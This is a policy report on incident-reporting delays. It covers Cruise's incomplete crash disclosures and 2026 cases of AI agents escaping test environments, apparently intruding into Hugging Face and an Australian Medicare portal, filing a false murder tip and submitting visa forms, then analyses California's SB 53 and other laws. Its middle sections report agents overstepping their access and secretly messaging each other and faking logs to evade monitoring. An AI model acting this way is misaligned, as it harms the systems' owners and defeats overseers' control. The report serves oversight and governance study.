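At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer wrote in the company's incident chat channel, which then had 77 members, that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Senior leaders discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. Video from nine cameras that showed the dragging had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but staff received no alert until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

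Six employees then prepared for a call with NHTSA. According to notes from the preparation, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but did not intend to raise it. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions, as Cruise usually did.

### What each agency learned

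Cruise spoke to several agencies on 3 October. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission oversees robotaxi services.

| Recipient | First briefing, 3 October | Access to the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 a.m. The playback kept failing, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. | Cruise sent it at 1:40 p.m. that day |
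| California DMV | Meeting at 11:30 a.m. Most Cruise attendees said they played the full video, with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended at the first stop. Cruise did not mention the dragging. | Cruise uploaded it on 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | Telephone call at about 12:30 p.m. Cruise did not mention the dragging. Its employee said he offered the video, but the commission's analyst denied this. | Cruise sent it on 19 October |
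| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Video call at 3:30 p.m. The video played properly, as many as six times. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. | They watched it on the call |

Reporters learned even less from Cruise, which showed them a clip that ended at the impact and said the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. Cruise was still saying this in the afternoon, hours after its leaders knew it was false.

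The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said in its order that it had learned of the second movement only through a discussion with another government agency, which it did not name. The agency could plausibly have been one of the city departments, which had seen the dragging and asked about it, but NHTSA also had the video by then. A local politician had also told *Forbes* about the dragging, and the magazine published his account on 6 October.

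On 10 October the DMV asked for footage that continued until police told Cruise's remote operator to disable the car. It probably suspected by then that something had happened after the impact. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that best showed the car pulling over. A DMV official objected that this was not the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. That remark partly supports Cruise's claim that it had at least started playing the full video on 3 October, but it does not show that the DMV saw the end.

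### On time but incomplete

Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the version in force at the time, Cruise had to report the crash within a day and then send updates. The instructions were to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash.

Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, well before the deadline. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote it and sent the draft to three colleagues. They included Fenrick and another lawyer, Andrew Rubenstein, who had been on the NHTSA call and had noted afterwards that the video cut out before the car moved again. The reviewers changed some of the wording, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. They were not an independent check, because two of them had just taken part in a briefing that also left it out.

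The second report, on 10 October, went wrong in a different way. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news about the incident either, and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise required a supervisor's approval only if the paralegal decided that something had changed, so nobody reviewed his decision that nothing had. Nuclear plants had a similar weakness when staff marked a failure "not reportable" and closed the file.

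The third report, on 3 November, was the first to state that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward. GM had pressed for the change. Rubenstein had thought it unnecessary because Cruise was about to disclose the movement in a recall notice.

Some employees said they had thought the report needed to describe only the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to include post-crash details. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on proving that the other driver had caused the crash, and concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion is fairly convincing for NHTSA, because Cruise had sent the agency the full video about an hour before filing the incomplete report. It is less convincing for the DMV, which waited ten days for the same file. Two interviewees described a colleague's relief that the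 DMV had not asked about the dragging. As the lawyers argued, this relief does not prove a plan to deceive, but it suggests that someone at Cruise knew the DMV had missed an important fact and did not correct it.

The omission mattered because Cruise kept operating cars with the same fault. On 3 October its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the company's leaders decided against it, so the cars stayed on California's roads for three more weeks. Cruise later recalled 950 of its driving systems.

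### The penalties

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. NHTSA said the settlement covered several incomplete reports, two of which had left out the dragging. According to Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise also had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the regulator every quarter for two years, with an optional third year. Cruise's review of its earlier reports was useful, even though the company conducted it itself. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise amended four reports that lacked necessary details about how the driving system had behaved.

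Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle allegations that it had withheld information and misled the public. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the Justice Department was also investigating. The DMV's suspension probably hurt Cruise more than these payments, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023.

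### Comparing what recipients know

The DMV found the gap in Cruise's account because another agency knew more. Agencies can make this kind of comparison without a whistleblower or access to the company's files, but they need to have different information and talk to each other. In this case, both happened partly by luck. The city departments, for example, learned about the dragging because the video happened to play properly on their call. Authorities that receive reports from developers of general AI models could make the same comparison, but only if more than one of them hears about the event.

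Comparing accounts is much less useful when every recipient gets the same incomplete one. Overnight, before they knew about the dragging, Cruise executives had asked for a 12-second clip that ended when the pedestrian landed in front of the car. If Cruise had shown every agency that clip, the agencies' accounts would have agreed, and all would have omitted the dragging. Only evidence from outside Cruise could have exposed this common-cause failure. On the morning of 3 October, a Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could work out that the car had moved by comparing footage from before the impact with bystanders' videos of where it stopped.

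### The case against duplicate reports

When two companies report the same crash, both spend time on it, and the extra report can distort the statistics. If one company makes a robotaxi's software, another makes the car, and a third operates it, a single crash could produce three reports. Counting each report as a separate crash would then make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are.

NHTSA said that its 2025 amendment would reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits of reporting. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists the main changes. A company no longer has to file a report every month or report a crash that another company has reported. The deadline for reporting crashes involving a death went from one day to five. More time would not have helped Cruise. It had known about the dragging for almost 11 hours when it filed its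 first report, but it left the dragging out then and again a week later.

The amended order still makes each company responsible for either reporting a crash or ensuring that another company has done so. A company with "materially different information" must also file its own report. This resembles the nuclear rule that excuses a director who actually knows that the regulator has been informed. But a company can't tell whether its information is different without knowing what the other one reported. NHTSA lets companies ask to keep parts of the written narrative confidential, and Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative. A second company that relied on the public version might not be able to spot a similar omission.

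Duplicates also let analysts use capture–recapture, as in the hospital example, to estimate how many crashes neither company reported. The estimate would probably be too low, because companies that share information tend to miss the same crashes. But analysts can't make even a rough estimate if the carmaker stops reporting any crash the operator has already reported.

Second reports might also have revealed when a company had misclassified a system. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse. If two reports on the same crash had disagreed, the agency would have had a reason to ask which was correct.

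NHTSA could have fixed the double counting while keeping the second report. It already encourages companies to cite the other report's identification number when they know of one. Making this compulsory would have let analysts count each crash once, though it would not have reduced the paperwork. Whether the second report is worth the paperwork depends on how independent the second company is. GM owned about 79% of Cruise's parent company. If GM had relied on Cruise for the facts, a GM report filed on 3 October could easily have left out the dragging too.

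## AI agents at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

Cruise's engineers knew within about six hours that their car had dragged a pedestrian. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a week to learn that its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and by then that company had announced the attack. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a series of websites, without a person approving each one. OpenAI later found that an agent had also entered a data portal belonging to Australia's Medicare scheme. Medicare apparently did not notice the intrusion until OpenAI emailed 83 days later.

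### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring, which uses an AI model to separate real threats from routine noise in security data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had also reported it to law enforcement.

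Hugging Face had not yet identified the AI model behind the agents and was still working out whether they had reached any customer data. It nevertheless advised users to replace their access tokens (digital keys to an account) and check for unusual activity, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an unnamed agent system. OpenAI concluded the same day that its own agents had probably carried it out. The two companies confirmed this in a joint statement the next day, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The dates alone don't prove that Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to check its agents, but Hugging Face, the victim, was clearly the first trigger. Whether or not California's AI incident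 law covered the attack, OpenAI could not have reported it before knowing about it.

A victim makes a good redundant trigger because it has its own evidence and does not answer to the developer. But it has to notice the attack, and Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do so because it is a technology company with automated monitoring and the agents left more than 17,000 recorded events. Even so, when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a model that it could run on its own computers. The operator of a small government statistics site might have had neither the monitoring nor the ability to run its own model.

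### From the Medicare portal to the Prime Minister's office

On 23 November 2026, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare incident, which Information Age used to build a timeline. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test entered the portal at around 4–5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, which is also correct because it was late morning on the 18th in San Francisco. The agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

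OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The company emailed the public tip-off inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Agency staff saw the email at 2:12 p.m. the next day. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness and rated the incident's impact as "low". The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5:26 p.m. that day, and Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

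| Step | Start and end | Delay | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Intrusion on 19 June to discovery in August | 43–54 days | OpenAI |
| Recognition and sending | Discovery to the email of 10 September | 29–40 days | OpenAI |
| Receipt | Email to the sweep of 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia, after OpenAI chose the inbox |
| Action: confirming the weakness and telling the signals agency | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days | Services Australia |
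| Action: telling the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia and its minister's office |

The first two delays are ranges because OpenAI learned of the intrusion sometime between 1 and 12 August, but they add up to 83 days whichever day it was. It is also unclear when OpenAI decided that Services Australia should know, so one row covers both recognition and sending. The delays on OpenAI's side make up 83 of the 92 days, or about 90%, between the intrusion and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office.

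### Why OpenAI waited

Ignorance of a rule explains very little of this. OpenAI did not discover the intrusion for 43 to 54 days, so knowing its reporting duties would not have helped during that time. After that, it knew what had happened and whose portal it was. Australia was still only considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, so OpenAI had no such scheme to overlook or misread. It sent the agency a notice anyway, so somebody there had recognised that the agency should be told.

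OpenAI may not have known the best address. That would explain the 35.5 hours in the inbox and perhaps some of the days that followed, but not the weeks before the email.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted more facts. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had already attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". By the time it emailed Services Australia, OpenAI could say that its review had found no evidence of deleted data or continuing access, which it might not have known on 12 August.

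But Services Australia could check those facts better, because it had the portal's logs. After the email arrived, its staff used them to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI had described. By waiting until it was more certain, OpenAI delayed telling the people with the best evidence. Hugging Face had published its notice within days, with larger gaps in its knowledge.

NHTSA's rule for serious crashes requires a report within five days, without waiting for verification. Under a similar rule, with the clock starting on 12 August, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 17 August. The email came 24 days after that.

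OpenAI also had reasons to delay an embarrassing email. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, and the Australian government later set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare intrusion was a criminal offence.

There is fairly good evidence against outright concealment, though. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed. If that is right, OpenAI could have hidden the breach by doing nothing. OpenAI also told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents in which its agents acted in ways their users did not intend. It may still have been reluctant about the timing, or it may have had a backlog, since it had to write notices to so many organisations.

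### Nine days on the receiving side

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the way OpenAI had sent its notice was unacceptable. The inbox it used was suitable for outside researchers reporting flaws in the portal, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own system. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have influenced the response. Information Age reports that on Monday 14 September the agency began by checking whether the vulnerability was real.

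By then the email was four days old. A daily sweep at a fixed time would have found it on Thursday afternoon, but staff saw it on Friday afternoon, so either Thursday's sweep missed it or the sweeps ran at irregular times. The weekend then passed before validation began. The agency's cyber security centre operated around the clock, but its analysts did not start working on the problem overnight until Monday. After its own weekend intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach somebody within minutes on any day. Services Australia could probably have saved several days by sending the inbox's messages to the people already on shift.

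Staff took the portal offline the same day they confirmed the weakness, about five and a half days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had copied the email to the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, the Directorate would have had the news more than five days earlier and could have chased Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government would hear. Contact was slow even after the Directorate became involved. On 17 September, it helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later.

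The "low" rating was a reasonable measure of damage, since nobody had found any loss of personal information, but a poor guide to who needed to know. This was the first incident of its kind in Australia, and OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. An official who heard about the Medicare case early could have asked other agencies to check their own systems. Instead, on 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister again described the incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications. Nuclear plant operators made a similar mistake when they judged a defective part only by its effect on their own reactor.

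The AI Safety Institute was not on the agency's list. On Saturday 19 September, somebody in the minister's office asked Garrett McDonald, Services Australia's chief information security officer, whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because the first priority had been to verify and contain the problem. The minister's representative suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards. The expectation of being asked seems to have prompted this contact as much as any procedure did.

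The officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September they saw news reports that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents, and wondered whether it would publish this one. McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to make the breach public "without mutual agreement". The portal had been offline for three days, so secrecy was less necessary to stop attackers from using the weakness. A veto over publication would also have removed one way other agencies might have learned of the intrusion.

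Services Australia had itself been slow to report data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the Australian National Audit Office found that the agency took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25. OpenAI took 29 to 40 days after discovery. The audit also found that the agency met the legal 30-day limit for assessing possible breaches in 2024–25, after missing it in the two previous years.

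### Searching old logs

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old logs. AI developers record what their agents do during training and tests, and can later search those records for unintended actions. OpenAI says it found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, so one victim's detection indirectly led to another victim being notified.

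The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's search goes back to November 2025. According to Information Age, it covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI uses AI models running on around 7,000 specialised chips to help with the review, because no human team could read that much.

Like the replay of radar recordings at Dallas–Fort Worth, this method can find events that neither the developer nor the victim noticed at the time, but it finds them late. Detection took more than half of the 83 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had detected the intrusion as it happened and taken just as long to send a notice, Services Australia would have been notified 29 to 40 days after the intrusion. OpenAI has promised more monitoring during the training of new models, which would shorten the detection delay if it works.

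Someone also has to be responsible for reading the logs. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment, which had left the models with internet access. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. It later complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this, and asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

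The results also depend on where reviewers look. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its review, which began in July. The company first searched cybersecurity tests in which models should have had no internet access, looking for incidents as serious as the three it had reported. It then extended the search to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, and finally to less serious behaviour. Starting with the worst cases was sensible, but it delayed the review of smaller incidents and left the people affected by them waiting longer.

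A developer that searches its own logs also decides what counts as an incident, so its log review is not an independent check. If it uses AI models to read the logs, they may overlook the same behaviour that its agents treated as acceptable, which would be a common-cause failure. An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by keeping its own records. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in a test that the institute had run.

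### A false murder tip and 20 visa forms

Anthropic's wider search led to further disclosures in October. On 18 July, a Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, stopped the automated testing that had produced the tip, and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The total of 81 days is almost the same as in the Medicare case, but far less of it came after discovery.

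The model had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as explaining that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer who searched only for breaches of those instructions could easily have missed the tip.

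The police could not act as a second trigger because their email system had marked the tip as spam, which kept it from homicide investigators and from anyone who might have wondered where it came from. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that the police asked to meet Anthropic as soon as they received its notice. They met on 8 October, and the police afterwards found the email still in the spam folder. The police then announced the incident before Anthropic published its report, whereas officials in Australia had tried to control when OpenAI could publish.

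At the Sydney hearing on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, promised that the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected such behaviour. By then Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week and had not yet told the police. It took nine days to tell them, which is arguably "a matter of days" but not very prompt for a false lead in a murder case. Orr also said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none, but how reassuring this is depends on how far the search had got.

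The second disclosure concerned 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but used the live State Department website when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. One dates from May 2026 and the other 19 from August, which PJ Media places in 2025 and the Greek edition of HuffPost, in *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, places in 2026. The date of Anthropic's notice is also uncertain. The table uses PJ Media's date, 8 October.

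| Incident | Occurred | Developer discovered it | Affected party received notice | Occurrence to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Not needed, as Hugging Face had found the attack itself | – |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| One visa form | May 2026 | Unclear | 8 October | 130–160 days |
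| 19 visa forms | August 2026 or August 2025 | Unclear | 8 October | 38–68 days, or more than 13 months |

If the 19 forms date from August 2026, the delay itself may have done some harm. If Anthropic had spotted the single form in May, it could have changed the test before the model sent the rest. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects this sort of behaviour. In taking this sensible precaution, Anthropic also admitted that its monitoring had not been reliable enough.

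Hugging Face, where the agents did the most to attract attention, is the only victim known to have noticed first. The Medicare intrusion and the spam-filtered tip left much fainter traces for the people affected. Knowing how many of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified had already found the problem themselves would give a rough capture rate for victims, like the one investigators calculated for hospitals.

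The visa forms affected policy faster than the larger intrusions did. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported on 9 October that the White House was demanding notification of such incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes this demand, the first action by the White House's new AI task force, to the visa case. Anthropic had described the incidents in its report as having minimal real-world impact, and Services Australia had similarly rated the Medicare intrusion "low". By contrast, Hoefer explains that under voluntary federal guidance from later that month, a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take counts as an incident if it compromises the developer's controls, even when nobody outside the company is affected.

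## What enacted AI incident laws require, and who checks

California's law on serious AI incidents had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

There was no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that American companies' disclosure duties depend on the kind of harm. A public company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material to investors must disclose it within four business days, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

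New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's AI Act also contain notification duties:

| Law | Reportable event | Who must report | Reporting clock | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or dangerous deception of a developer by its own model | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days from discovery. 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
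| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Large developers | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The model's provider | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days from awareness | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
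| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | The system's provider, whom the user must inform | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | Set by member states | Not yet |

Illinois has passed a related law, SB 315, whose main novelty is a requirement for outside auditors.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers". According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

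A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can amend its report if it learns more, so it has little reason to delay reporting until an investigation is complete.

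If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident". This could be a police force or a public safety agency, but the statute leaves the choice to the developer and names no single call centre like the one for hazardous cargo. If an agent entered a hospital's network on a Saturday night, the developer would have to work out whether to call the police, a health regulator or a federal cybersecurity agency.

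SB 53's reporting section also doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agents entered, so a developer could comply fully with the law while that organisation remained unaware of the intrusion.

### When has a company discovered an incident?

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but the reporting section does not define discovery. In a hypothetical case, an engineer sees on 1 March that a model has disabled part of the company's monitoring, and the responsible officer hears about it on 20 March. The report is due on 16 March if the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, and on 4 April if only the officer's does.

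American courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to their employer, which favours the earlier date. But the company could reply that the engineer had discovered only a fault, and that nobody discovered a critical safety incident until someone who understood the definition looked at the fault. Other regulators have specified in advance when the reporting period starts. Under the road safety regulator's rule, it starts when a carmaker receives the data, even if nobody has read it, whereas under the nuclear rule on defective parts it starts only when somebody completes a document identifying the problem.

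The dispute could easily have arisen over the attack on Hugging Face, for which California later sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. The reporting period for the earlier escape might have started weeks before that, depending on who saw the signs and what they understood.

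The reporting section also sets no deadline for engineers to tell the responsible officer. However, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can be penalised for breaking that framework. If the framework promised that staff would pass on suspected incidents within a day, the state could enforce that promise, but each developer decides whether to make it.

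### Why Hugging Face fell below the threshold

California Compute (2025) reproduces a legislative analysis that lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
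4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and, as Goodwin (2025) notes, that it show "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes cyberattacks without human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, but only if the risk is on that scale.

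The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a loss of control, but it fails all three tests. The third requires a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and the first also requires an injury. It fails the second because nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

The fourth is much closer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test measured how good its models were at hacking, and the models were supposed to stay inside the test environment. Mission Local reports that, according to an investigation by the AI research nonprofit METR, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If those acts were meant to defeat OpenAI's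 monitoring, they look like deception that the test was not designed to elicit.

The result then depends on the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents trying to steal the answers to a test posed no risk of killing 50 people. The counterargument is that agents that can escape, coordinate and hide their tracks could do far more harm with another goal. The definition does not make clear how much extra risk is "material", so neither reading is unreasonable.

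Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR's findings made evidence of faked logs public later that month. He may still have been right, because the condition about catastrophic risk is hard to meet. But if OpenAI knew about the faked logs by then, its decision about whether it had to report the attack was harder than the official statement suggests.

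### The dispute over a narrow threshold

Cal OES defended the result to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This argument is serious because developers run many tests to provoke bad behaviour, and if they had to report every instance, the companies that tested most would look the most dangerous. A small state office could also receive more reports than it could read, as air traffic investigators did when automatic alerts multiplied.

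The governor's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. According to the California Legislature, the state's technology department must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend any changes. Legislators could start with a high threshold and lower it once they knew more about real incidents.

A high threshold keeps the state from learning about incidents that fall below it. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, so they exclude the kind of near misses that aviation regulators collect.

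Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its broader predecessor, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could create a false sense of security. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, although he had earlier told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked the state to widen SB 53.

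The worry about workload also seems weak for the most serious behaviour. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Ten developers with 80 such incidents each would produce 800 reports, about as many as the air traffic offices once expected in a day. That number depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, and a much lower threshold would produce far more reports. But California could require notice whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, and not for every failed test, and the critics have the better case on this narrower point.

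### Employees and the public as second triggers

SB 53 lets people outside the responsible officer's control start the process. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal where members of the public and developers can report critical safety incidents. A victim could use it, and so could a researcher who found an agent's messages on a public website.

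This trigger has two weaknesses. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and the portal has to include a question about why the incident qualifies, which outsiders often can't answer. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents, let alone whether that model had deceived its developer. It could have reported the attack, but Cal OES would have had to find out the rest.

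Large frontier developers must give certain staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic danger or breaches of the law. The company must send the person who used it monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The channel should help when a middle manager has ignored a warning. It helps less when the leadership already knows and prefers to stay silent, because both ordinary and anonymous reports go to the company. A quarterly report to directors may also arrive long after the 15-day deadline.

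The law also bans retaliation against employees who take such concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and entitles those who successfully sue to their legal fees. But its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. A network engineer who noticed strange traffic from a test environment might not be covered, even though they could well be the first to see an escape.

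California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees if they reasonably believe someone broke the law. Whether anyone did can be hard to judge when an AI agent enters a system and no human intended it. If the event also falls below SB 53's threshold, the company can stay silent without breaching a reporting duty, so the engineer would have to rely on a reasonable belief that some other law was broken.

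In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has tested the accusation. If it is true, a formal reporting channel would have been little help to employees who didn't feel able to use it.

### Who looks for missing reports

Cal OES reviews the reports it receives, but that review does not include searching for incidents that developers failed to report. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to search a developer's logs. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the final bill left out its predecessor's audit provisions. Wiener predicted that these provisions could return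 under the next governor.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. How much this helps with incident notification depends on what the auditors examine. Auditors under the earlier California bill would have assessed whether a developer followed its own safety protocols. A developer could pass such an audit by showing that it had a reporting procedure and staff trained to use it. To find missing reports, an auditor would have to compare a sample of logs with the notices the developer had sent, much as investigators did with hospital records.

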